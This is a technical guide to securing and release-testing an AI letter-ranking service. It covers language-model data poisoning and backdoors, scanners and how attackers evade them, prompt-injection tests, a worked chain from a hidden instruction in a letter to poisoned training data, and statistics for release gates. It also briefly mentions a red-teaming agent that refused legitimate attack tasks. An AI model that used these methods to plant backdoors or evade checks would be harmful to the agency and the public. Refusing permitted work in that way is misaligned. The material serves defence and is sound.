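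In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that the number of documents needed to poison a large model stays nearly constant as its training dataset grows. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the attack harder on larger datasets. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

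Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of what it wrote, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

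One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

Fine-tuning matters more to the document-sorting service, because that is when the model is trained on letters from the public. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused when a similar phrase replaced it, so a tester could try a phrase close to the trigger and see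 nothing wrong.

The attacks in the study had simple, easily measured aims, and the largest model was small by current standards. A subtler aim, such as lowering the rank of complaints about one company, might need more examples. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The contractor cannot rely on this, because the rate of decline varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also note that nobody has studied in depth how easily a real attacker could gain access to fine-tuning data. The study shows that adding more clean letters is a poor defence, so the contractor has to control who can contribute examples and look for backdoors in the finished model.

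### Searching a trained model for backdoors

Some scanners try to recover the trigger from the model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, which may include poisoned examples it has memorised, and uses that text to look for the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a harder test, it found a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

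These results are promising, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of them. The method also depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 short passages that the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's starting assumption, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leave very little for the method to find.

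Another approach examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The researchers fixed the rule before testing it on new backdoors in two small language models. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. When the attacker knew about the scan and trained the model to evade it, the method failed in all 16 cases. In eight of those models, the attacker hid the traces by filling part of the model with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

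Scanners also tend to look for a particular kind of trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the existing scanner BAIT missed backdoors that responded to the length of the input rather than to a trigger phrase. Checking prompts as they arrive does not solve this problem. The ready-made prompt scanners tested in *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) flagged almost none of the prompts containing an inserted trigger word.

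A backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal computations while it runs. In models with deliberately planted backdoors, the probes could separate triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. An attacker who knew about a probe might train the model to evade it, and the same probe might not work on another family of models.

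A contractor can measure how well a scanner detects backdoors in its model by planting some in copies of the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes a larger study of this kind, with 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The contractor could scan ten clean copies and ten backdoored copies with different triggers, then repeat the test whenever the base model changes. This would give a detection rate for the kinds of backdoor the contractor thought to plant. A positive scan is a good reason to hold a release until someone has investigated, but a negative scan cannot make up for training data of unknown origin.

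### Tests of the assembled application

The last automated tests use the complete package of model, prompt, program, tools and permissions. The contractor runs this package in a separate copy of the production system with invented letters and accounts. The test program submits documents and records what the application does, including which files it opens, what data it requests from the database and where it sends the results.

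If the service can look up earlier letters from the same sender, the suite sends it a letter from an invented person, with instructions hidden in the text to fetch another person's letters. The test fails if the other person's letters appear in the model's input or output. The log records whether the model requested them, whether the database allowed the request and what it returned.

A pass may only mean that the model did not follow the instructions this time. The contractor should repeat the test with the model replaced by a small program that always makes the forbidden request. If the database rejects that request, the permissions will protect the letters even when a new attack works on the model. This test does not depend on the model's weights, so it gives the same result every time and stays useful after retraining.

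The suite should also test for conventional faults. It should send damaged PDFs, very long letters and large batches, and check that the service switches to sorting by date when the model stops responding. In Ahmed's case study, preparing the data took nearly 75% of the total processing time, which a test of the model alone would not have shown. A similarly slow step in the document-sorting service would let an attacker delay the post with a few files that are hard to process.

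Application tests miss attacks that take effect after the test ends. A letter that does no harm today may become a poisoned training example in two weeks, and a suite that resets the system after each run will never detect the effect. The test copy may also differ from the real service, particularly in its permissions, because administrators often grant extra access in production to fix an urgent problem and forget to remove it. The contractor can catch some of these differences by automatically comparing the two systems' permissions before each release and every night.

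## Setting the threshold at which a release is blocked

The attack suite might show that 3 of 1,000 hostile letters were ranked among the ten most urgent. This result is an estimate of the true attack success rate, because a language model can ignore a hidden instruction on one run and follow it on the next, and the suite holds only a small sample of the letters someone could write. The release gate needs a rule for turning that estimate into a decision.

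The agency should set the limit before it sees any results. Suppose it expects 50 people a year to try to push their own letters up the pile, with one letter each. At a true attack success rate of 1%, there is about a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. The agency decides it can accept this risk, because a clerk would soon notice one misplaced letter, and sets the limit at 1%.

### How many attacks have to fail

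Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacks are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance that all *n* of them fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency wants a version with a true rate of 1% to pass no more than 5% of the time:

*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1*

The contractor must therefore run 299 attacks, and all of them must fail. Kaur (2026) arrives at the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

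The same formula gives an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate consistent with a test result at a chosen confidence level. After *n* attacks and no successes, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or just under 1% for 299 attacks. A limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many attacks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same bound for errors in reading documents and calculates that a limit of 0.1% would take about 2,995 trials.

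The 95% is how often the method works. The chance that a passing version is below the limit can differ, because it also depends on how good the contractor's versions usually are.

Many teams calculate error bars with a formula that assumes a large sample. After 20 attacks with no successes, this formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, although the exact upper bound is 14%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred test items. They recommend other standard methods, such as the Wilson interval, that still work when every trial has the same result.

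### Wrongly passed and wrongly blocked releases

A gate can wrongly pass a release whose true attack success rate is at or above the limit, or wrongly block one whose true rate is below it. The 299-attack rule limits the probability of the first error to 5% but does not limit the second. A version with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so the gate blocks it about 78% of the time.

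Running more attacks helps if the gate also tolerates a few successes. With 1,000 attacks, the chance of exactly *k* successes comes from the binomial formula:

*P(k) = C(1000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ*

Here C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attacks succeed. At a true rate of 1%, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 successes add up to 2.9%. Including 5 successes raises the total to 6.6%, which is over the agency's 5% limit, so the gate can allow at most 4 successes. At a true rate of 0.5%, the same five chances are 0.7%, 3.3%, 8.4%, 14.0% and 17.6%, so the version passes about 44% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing at other true rates.

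| True attack success rate | 299 attacks, no successes allowed | 1,000 attacks, up to 4 successes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | below 0.01% |

The contractor needs a true rate well under the limit to ship reliably. A release with a true rate of 0.2% passes the longer test in most fortnights, but even a release with a rate of 0.1% fails the shorter test a quarter of the time.

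A gate may block a version that is clearly bad or one that has not been shown to be good. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents after each change, therefore adds "inconclusive" to pass and fail. In the 1,000-attack test, 16 or more successful attacks would be good evidence that the true rate is above 1%, because a version at exactly 1% produces that many less than 5% of the time. With 5 to 15 successes, the evidence is too weak to show whether the rate is above or below 1%. The gate should still block such a version, but a person can then decide whether to run more attacks or repair it immediately.

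Extra attacks need a stopping rule that the contractor has written down beforehand. Bhardwaj used a sequential test, which weighs the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. It needed 78% fewer runs than a test of fixed length. His experiments covered ordinary tasks such as customer support, so the saving may differ for rare attacks. Rerunning a failed test until it passes raises the chance of approving a version that should be blocked. A version with a true attack success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-attack test once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries with new attacks.

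### Attacks that resemble each other

All these figures assume that the attacks are independent, but in a typical suite they are not. Testers write a few dozen templates and generate many letters from each by changing names, dates and wording. If the model resists one letter from a template, it will probably resist the others, so the extra letters add little information.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With *m* letters from each template and a correlation of *ρ* between results within a template, *n* letters are worth about

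*n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

independent ones. If 300 letters come from 30 templates, with ten from each, and the correlation is an assumed 0.5, they are worth 300 / 5.5, or about 55. The 95% upper bound after 300 failures is then roughly 5%, not 1%. Writing more letters from the same templates barely helps, because at this correlation 30 templates can never be worth more than 60 independent attacks.

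The effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, a measure of how far chance moves the score, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. Sending the same letter to the model five times causes the same problem, so those five results also belong in one group.

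The contractor cannot estimate the correlation from a suite in which every attack fails. The contractor has to estimate it from older versions that some attacks defeated, or make the estimate unnecessary by using one letter from each of 299 templates.

Improving the attacks can also provide more evidence than adding more of them. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, so a single failure is nine times as likely with a strong model as with a weak one. With ordinary prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on a weak model and 0.05% on a strong one, equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 prompts, all failing. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model doesn't help the tester distinguish them, however high its success rate.

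### False alarms over a year

A small chance of wrongly blocking each release adds up over 26 releases a year. If the gate wrongly blocks 5% of good releases, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. A contractor whose versions have a true rate of 0.2% faces roughly this chance with the 1,000-attack test. Lowering the true rate to 0.1% would reduce the yearly chance to about 9%. Otherwise, the contractor should expect an unnecessary delay in most years and warn the agency in advance, or everyone may start ignoring the gate after the first false alarm.

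If each of five types of attack has its own limit and a 5% false-alarm rate, a good release has a 23% chance of failing at least one test. The chance of passing a bad release does not grow in the same way, because a release that is weak against one type of attack still has to pass the test for that type. To state all five upper bounds together with 95% confidence, however, the agency has to divide the 5% chance of error among them, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* explains. At 1% each, every type needs 459 failed attacks instead of 299.

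### Mistakes by the automated grader

A program can easily check whether a letter reached the top ten. If a second language model grades the result instead, the gate measures both models' combined errors.

Suppose the grader overlooks one successful attack in five. A true success rate of 1% is then measured as 0.8%, and the version passes the 299-attack test 9% of the time instead of 5%. The contractor would need 373 attacks to bring that back to 5%. False alarms are an even bigger problem when successes are rare. If the grader wrongly reported a success in 1% of failed attacks, the 299-attack rule would block 95% of perfectly secure versions.

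A person should therefore read every reported success, which is quick because there are few. Reading every reported failure would take far too long, so the contractor can instead give the grader 100 outputs from attacks known to have worked and count how many it misses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that hostile text can also fool a grading model, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. If the contractor changes the grader, it should also regrade the previous version's outputs, because otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in security.

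### Comparison with the previous version

A new version can stay under the limit and still be worse than the one it replaces. The gate can test for this by running the same attacks on both versions, but comparing only the two totals is unreliable. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

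Comparing the results attack by attack removes much of this noise. Suppose 4 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the old version of the document-sorting service and 9 of 1,000 against the new one. If the versions were equally secure and each was tested with an unrelated set of attacks, a split at least this bad would occur about 13% of the time. But suppose the contractor used the same attacks on both, and the 9 successes include the original 4. Then only five results have changed, all for the worse. If the versions were equally secure, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so all five would be for the worse only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison wherever two models answer the same questions. If the five attacks that succeeded only against the new version all come from one template, however, they amount to little more than a single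 change.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a gate that compares versions. It could require a new model to be two percentage points more accurate than the old one, or to differ from the old one on no more than 10% of predictions. The second condition would be useful for the document-sorting service, because an unexplained change in how it ranks ordinary letters is worth investigating even if every attack fails.

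Comparing each release with the previous one cannot replace the fixed limit. If the gate allowed the attack success rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points at each release, the rate could rise by 2.6 points over a year of 26 releases without the gate blocking any of them.

### Security evaluation curves

A single attack success rate applies to one level of attacker effort. A security evaluation curve plots the rate against the attacker's effort, which might be the number of attempts, the number of words the attacker may alter, or the ε that limits changes to an image.

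The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measured two points on such a curve in early 2025. According to NIST's *Technical Blog*, its staff tried to make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks by hiding instructions in the material it was reading. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded. The average was only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others, so a contractor cannot work out the rest of a curve from one average.

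The curves for two versions can also cross. Suppose 1% of attackers get a letter past the current version of the document-sorting service at the first attempt, and 3% within 25 attempts. For the candidate, the figures are 0.5% and 10%. A gate that tests each letter once would favor the candidate, even though it is more vulnerable to repeated attempts. The agency could set one limit for a single attempt and another for 25, since posting 25 letters costs little. Outsiders who never see the rankings cannot easily learn from each failure, so their curve should use attempts made without feedback. A second curve could cover a person with a clerk's account.

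NIST also advises testers to assess each harmful task separately, because a rare success may do much more damage than a common one. An agency that uses AI to rank letters might accept a 1% success rate for attacks that use a letter to raise its own rank, but no successes for attacks that use a letter to extract another person's correspondence. Attack tests cannot show that the rate is zero, so the agency has to enforce that limit through database permissions, which the pipeline can check with a pass-or-fail test.

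### Who may waive a failed gate

When the gate blocks a release, the current version stays in service, and it may be less secure than the candidate. Suppose a newly published attack works 3% of the time on the current version and 1.5% of the time on the candidate. Both rates exceed the limit, but shipping the candidate would halve the attack's success rate. The agency therefore needs a way to make exceptions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for one application that can also trigger a rollback to an earlier version, which would be the better choice if that version resists the new attack.

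The person whose delivery is late should not grant the exception. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a business stakeholder directs security policy and a specialist engineer carries out the tests. For the document-sorting service, the contractor's engineer could explain the failure and recommend a waiver, but a named official at the agency should decide, because the agency and the people who write to it would suffer any harm.

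The official should record the failed result, the reason for shipping anyway and any temporary protection, such as having a clerk check the ten top-ranked letters each morning. The waiver should expire at the next release two weeks later, so that an unrepaired weakness needs a new decision. The agency can also rule out waivers for some failures. A missing signature on a model file, for example, involves no statistical doubt, and the contractor can usually fix it the same day. If the official signs a waiver for most releases, the agency needs to find out whether the limit is too strict or the service is not secure enough.

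### Fixed suites and attackers who adapt

A clean result on 299 letters supports a claim about letters like those in the suite. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain because it also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. A real attacker looks for whatever works, so the attacker's letters may belong to neither group.

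A fixed suite also loses value as developers learn from it. Even if they never see the test cases, they see whether each release passes and can keep the changes that seem to help. Renggli and colleagues calculated how many more examples an accuracy test needs to compensate for this. After *H* releases there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and failures, and a cautious tester has to allow for all of them. Checking 32 models to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 63,000 examples if developers never learn the results and about 157,000 if they learn each one immediately.

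By the same reasoning, the document-sorting service would need a suite of 2,092 attacks, with no successes allowed, to keep the chance of wrongly passing any bad release in a whole year below 5%. Even a version with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test only 12% of the time. Replacing the suite every quarter is more practical, because a suite used for six releases needs only 712 attacks. This still assumes that developers see only passes and failures. But the engineers need the successful letters to repair the model, and once they have trained it on those letters, a clean result is weak evidence about new wordings.

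A fixed test can greatly understate the risk of attack. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of these defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. NIST had earlier found the same pattern on a smaller scale. A new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then developed attacks for the new version, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used during development. Both results concern models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

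There are still good arguments for fixed suites. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends replaying past incidents, red-team attacks and artificial edge cases after every change to the model or its tools. A suite used this way only has to work as a regression test. Old weaknesses can easily return when the contractor retrains the model or adds a defence that conflicts with an earlier one. Old attacks also remain dangerous because anyone can copy them from a website, while developing a new one takes skill and time. The paired comparison between versions also requires running the same attacks on both. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider resistance to automated attacks necessary for security but not sufficient.

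Kaur also defends fixed tests on statistical grounds, at least for common failures. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known public test set AdvBench, the odds that its true failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. These calculations apply only to the kinds of attack in the test, so they do not address the objection about attackers who adapt.

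The two positions are compatible if the gate uses separate sets of attacks. The contractor can keep a regression set of every attack that has ever worked, let its engineers study it, and block any version in which a repaired weakness returns. The 1% limit should apply to a second set that the engineers do not see. Each quarter, the red team supplies a new second set, and the old one moves into the regression set. Attacks that the red team adapts to the current version need a separate score, because their success rate depends on the team's time and skill. If one of them works, the contractor should repair the weakness even if the version passed the other two tests.

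## Human-led attacks and checks after deployment

A suite of automated attacks tests each part of a system against its own limit. A person who finds a small fault can explore what else it makes possible, and may reach the training data from a harmless letter in a few steps.

For example, the document-sorting service might show clerks a one-line reason for each ranking. A red-team member mails a letter containing a hidden instruction, and the model copies a phone number from the letter into that line. The letter keeps its proper rank, so the attack suite would count the attack as failed. A clerk calls the number, and the red-team member, posing as the contractor's help desk, persuades the clerk to read out a login code. The clerk's account can still write to a cloud folder that an administrator opened for a data transfer last year. That folder now holds the corrections for the next retraining,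 so the red team can change the urgency labels.

An engineer would probably rate each of these faults as minor. Different organisations are responsible for them, and none of these organisations sees the whole chain. Twenty minor faults can form 6,840 chains of three (20 × 19 × 18), most of which are useless to an attacker. A skilled attacker quickly discards those by asking what each step gives access to.

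Human testers also miss many weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, but nobody found more than 13, and most were found by only one or two people. The agency should therefore change at least some of its testers from time to time.

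### A cooperative search, then a realistic attack

The Pentagon's *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (February 2025) sets out a two-part security test. In the first part, testers work openly with the people who build and run the system to find as many vulnerabilities as they can. In the second, a red team carries out a realistic attack while users and defenders do their normal jobs.

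The cooperative search should come before the red team's attack because the two have different purposes. In the search, the contractor could show testers the document-sorting service's accounts, settings and earlier results so they don't spend days finding them, and then repair the flaws they find. If the red team attacked first, it might get in through an outdated library on the first morning and learn little about whether anyone at the agency would notice a more careful intruder. The attack should show how long the staff take to detect the intrusion, how they respond, and whether urgent letters still reach a clerk in the meantime.

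A full search and attack take longer than the two weeks between releases, so the agency can test the stable parts in depth and the changes often. The registry, the cloud storage, the filing program and the clerks' procedures change slowly, so testers could examine one thoroughly each quarter and cover all four in a year. At each release, a tester could spend half a day with an engineer going through what has changed and testing whatever the automated suite doesn't cover. After a retest trigger, such as a new tool, testers would do a deeper search sooner.

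This division has a weakness, because a change may matter only when combined with an old fault. The forgotten folder in the example did no harm until someone started storing corrections there. Testers should therefore keep a list of unrepaired minor faults and check at each release whether the changes connect any of them.

The realistic attack should run against the live service while releases continue, since a real attacker would face the same changes. A two-week attack will usually span two versions, so the red team has to record which version each step worked on, then retry successful steps on the current one.

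The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), is also trying to avoid repeated work. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office planned to use data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use in its own assessments. This would save time, but a contractor has a reason to choose favourable tests. Independent testers could guard against that by repeating a random sample of the contractor's tests.

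### The shortage of red teams

Red teams have been scarce for years. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, a chapter of its fiscal 2021 report, covers 45 assessments of networks, systems and missions during military exercises. The office found that the Pentagon's red teams were "stretched thin by high demand" and lacked the people and tools to imitate advanced adversaries routinely. It had paid for long-running attacks at six military commands, because a red team with more than a week or two can move more quietly and find less obvious weaknesses. But planners and operators were so few that the office called these operations more "part-time" than persistent. It asked for more resources and for automation.

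In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E similarly asks for more trained operational testers, assessment teams and red teams to meet rising demand. It also wants them to know more about cloud systems and about attacks and defences that use AI. After recent cuts to the testing workforce, it plans to study which skills are missing. Neither chapter counts the missing testers, so they cannot show whether the shortage has grown or shrunk since 2021.

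Civilian buyers may have to wait too. According to *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, the wait for a commercial tester can be up to six weeks. The document-sorting service would have had three new releases in that time.

One red team cannot test every release. If the cooperative search takes one week and the attack two, testing all 26 releases would take about 78 team-weeks a year. Quarterly testing would take about 12, so one team could cover at most four such services.

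### AI agents as penetration testers

An AI agent, here a language model that plans its own steps and uses hacking tools, might relieve the shortage. Lin and colleagues tested several agents on the same university network as the ten professionals. In their own agent, ARTEMIS, a supervising model launches other models to investigate targets in parallel, and a separate step checks their findings. They ran it for 16 hours but counted only the first 10 hours, to match the professionals' time. More difficult and more severe findings scored higher.

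| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 (typical rate) |
| ARTEMIS with models from several companies | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | about $60 (typical rate) |

The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a professional. The cheaper version beat five of them, but nearly half of its findings were wrong. The costs in the table cover only model use. They exclude the time of the research team member who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and of the person from the university's IT department who monitored the network.

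The agents and the people missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, reported less serious faults in the same product and moved on, though it found the serious one when the researchers gave it hints. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Their browsers refused to load the server's outdated page, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line. The best professionals were also more likely to chain weaknesses together, using one to go further into the network.

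The IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked, and the rules prohibited phishing. The results are therefore better evidence of performance in a cooperative search than in a realistic attack, and they provide no evidence about attack chains that depend on deceiving an employee. The sample was too small for firm statistical comparisons, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

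Evidence from 2026 covers many more attempts, but in less realistic settings. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reported a test in which 19 models attacked 300 controlled servers with no advance knowledge of the targets. Success rates reached 69.3%, but this figure does not estimate how often agents would break into real companies.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, gave 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all participants but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, and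 three challenges went unsolved by any AI team. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported the same pattern from Hack The Box benchmarks. The overall figures may overstate the agents' ability if many of the human teams were beginners, so the comparison among top teams is more useful to an agency choosing a red team.

Agents seem to have particular trouble with attacks that take several stages. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of credentials, sessions and routes between stages. For example, an agent might find a clerk's login code and fail to use it on a storage folder an hour later.

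Agents can also attack a language model directly. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that let one person run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals and had a success rate of 85%. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so we can infer little from this rate about the strongest current models. A full assessment would take days, and the agent sometimes refused to prepare legitimate attacks because its own model classified them as harmful.

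For now, agents are more useful for the cooperative search than for the realistic attack. If an agent took over the whole search for the document-sorting service, the red team's work would fall from 12 weeks a year to eight, and one team could cover six services instead of four. The actual saving would be smaller, because people still have to check the findings and make sure the agent stays within the systems it is permitted to test. The agency could run an agent against a test copy every week and leave the red team to look for chains and test the staff.

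The Infosecurity Magazine article goes further and predicts the end of human penetration testing. Its author found AI tools faster than people and at least as accurate in side-by-side tests, but gives no figures. The contest results and the trouble with chains suggest it is too early to dismiss human red teams.

### Logs, planted letters and alarms

Even quarterly attacks leave most days untested, so the contractor also has to monitor the live service. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), a policy memo, treats monitoring as a continuous security assessment of the platforms in use, with dashboards to inform decisions and alerts to allow a quick response. DOT&E also wants to work with industry to build diagnostics into software to catch faults early.

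Logging comes first, because the other checks depend on it. For each letter, the document-sorting service should record the hash of the model and prompt, the rank, any tool the model used, and any later correction by a clerk. It should also record every change to the registry and the training data. Nobody who can change the model should be able to edit the logs; otherwise, an intruder with an engineer's account could erase the evidence. The logs contain personal details, so the contractor should restrict access to them and delete them on a fixed schedule.

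Planted test inputs show whether the live service still gives the right answers. Every day, the agency could add ten invented urgent letters that the last good version always ranked correctly. If a fault buries 5% of urgent letters at random, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of burying at least one planted letter on the first day, and a 92% chance within a working week. The planted letters should be indistinguishable from real ones to both the model and the contractor's engineers. The agency has to keep its own list of the planted letters and remove them before the next retraining.

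Planted letters will miss a backdoor that affects only complaints about one company, unless some of them mention that company. A drift alarm on real letters may catch it, but not if the backdoor affects too few letters. Suppose 2,000 letters arrive each working day and the service normally marks 8% of them, or 160, as urgent. On almost every day, the number would fall between about 124 and 196 through chance variation alone. If the model fails to mark the two urgent complaints a day about one company, the total falls from 160 to 158, which is too small a change to trigger the alarm.

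The alarm therefore has to monitor each company separately. Suppose 40 companies each attract ten complaints a day, of which 20% are urgent. The chance of no urgent complaints about a given company in two days is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Checking all 40 companies every two days would cause a false alarm about once a week. Checking every four days would reduce this to about once in three years, but eight urgent complaints could go unread before the alarm sounded. The agency could have a clerk read a company's complaints when the two-day alarm sounds, and stop the model when the four-day alarm sounds.

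### Returning to the last good version

When an alarm turns out to be real, the contractor can roll the service back to an earlier version. This should be the newest version that the contractor has no reason to distrust, which may not be the previous one. If someone poisoned the corrections in March and the agency discovers it in May, the April versions may all have the same backdoor. The contractor therefore needs to keep several months of signed packages. Each package needs to be complete, because an old model may not work with the current program.

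An old version may be vulnerable to an attack that a later version resists. If there is time, the contractor should run the current regression set on the old version before switching to it. If no version is safe, the service can sort by date until the contractor has repaired one.

Rolling back the model does not undo its earlier decisions. At 2,000 letters a day, two weeks with a bad version leaves 20,000 letters to rank again, starting with those the bad version ranked last. The contractor also has to remove the poisoned examples from the dataset, or the next retraining may bring the backdoor back. The quarterly attack is a good time to practise these steps and measure how long they take.

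### Turning a finding into an automated test

A red team should not have to find the same weakness twice. For a successful letter, the contractor could follow these steps:

1. An engineer repeats the attack on a test copy of the version that the red team attacked, and saves the letter and the logs.
2. The engineer removes one part of the letter at a time to find out what makes it work, then writes variations with different wording.
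3. The new test runs on the old version, where it must detect the attack, and on the repaired version, where the attack must fail. A test that passes both versions is useless.
4. The contractor adds the letter and its variations to the regression set, and searches the live logs for signs that someone has already used the same method.

An attack chain needs a test for each step as well as one for the whole chain. In the earlier example, the pipeline can check that the model doesn't copy telephone numbers into the reason line and that clerks' accounts cannot write to the training data. It cannot check whether a clerk would read a login code to a stranger, so staff training covers that step and the red team tries it again in its next attack.

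### Continuous authorisation

A US government system must be authorised before it goes into service, and this can take much longer than building a new version. ATARC, a forum for government and industry, estimates in its *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) that a first authorisation takes 6 to 36 months and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system. Even in six months, the document-sorting service would go through 13 releases.

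Continuous authorisation, described in the *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* from the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, bases permission to operate on live evidence about security instead of a periodic review. An organisation with this authorisation may keep assessing and deploying parts of a system without a new authorisation each time, as long as they stay within agreed risk limits. The U.S. Army lists four components: an existing authorisation, certified platforms and pipelines, release management, and continuous monitoring.

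If the agency adopted continuous authorisation, its official would approve the contractor's pipeline, release gate and monitoring once. Each fortnightly version that passed the gate could then go live without another signature. The official would also decide what suspends the permission, such as a day without logs, a serious weakness still open after two weeks, or more than 13 weeks without a red-team attack. Without such conditions, the approval could become permanent, with nobody reviewing it.

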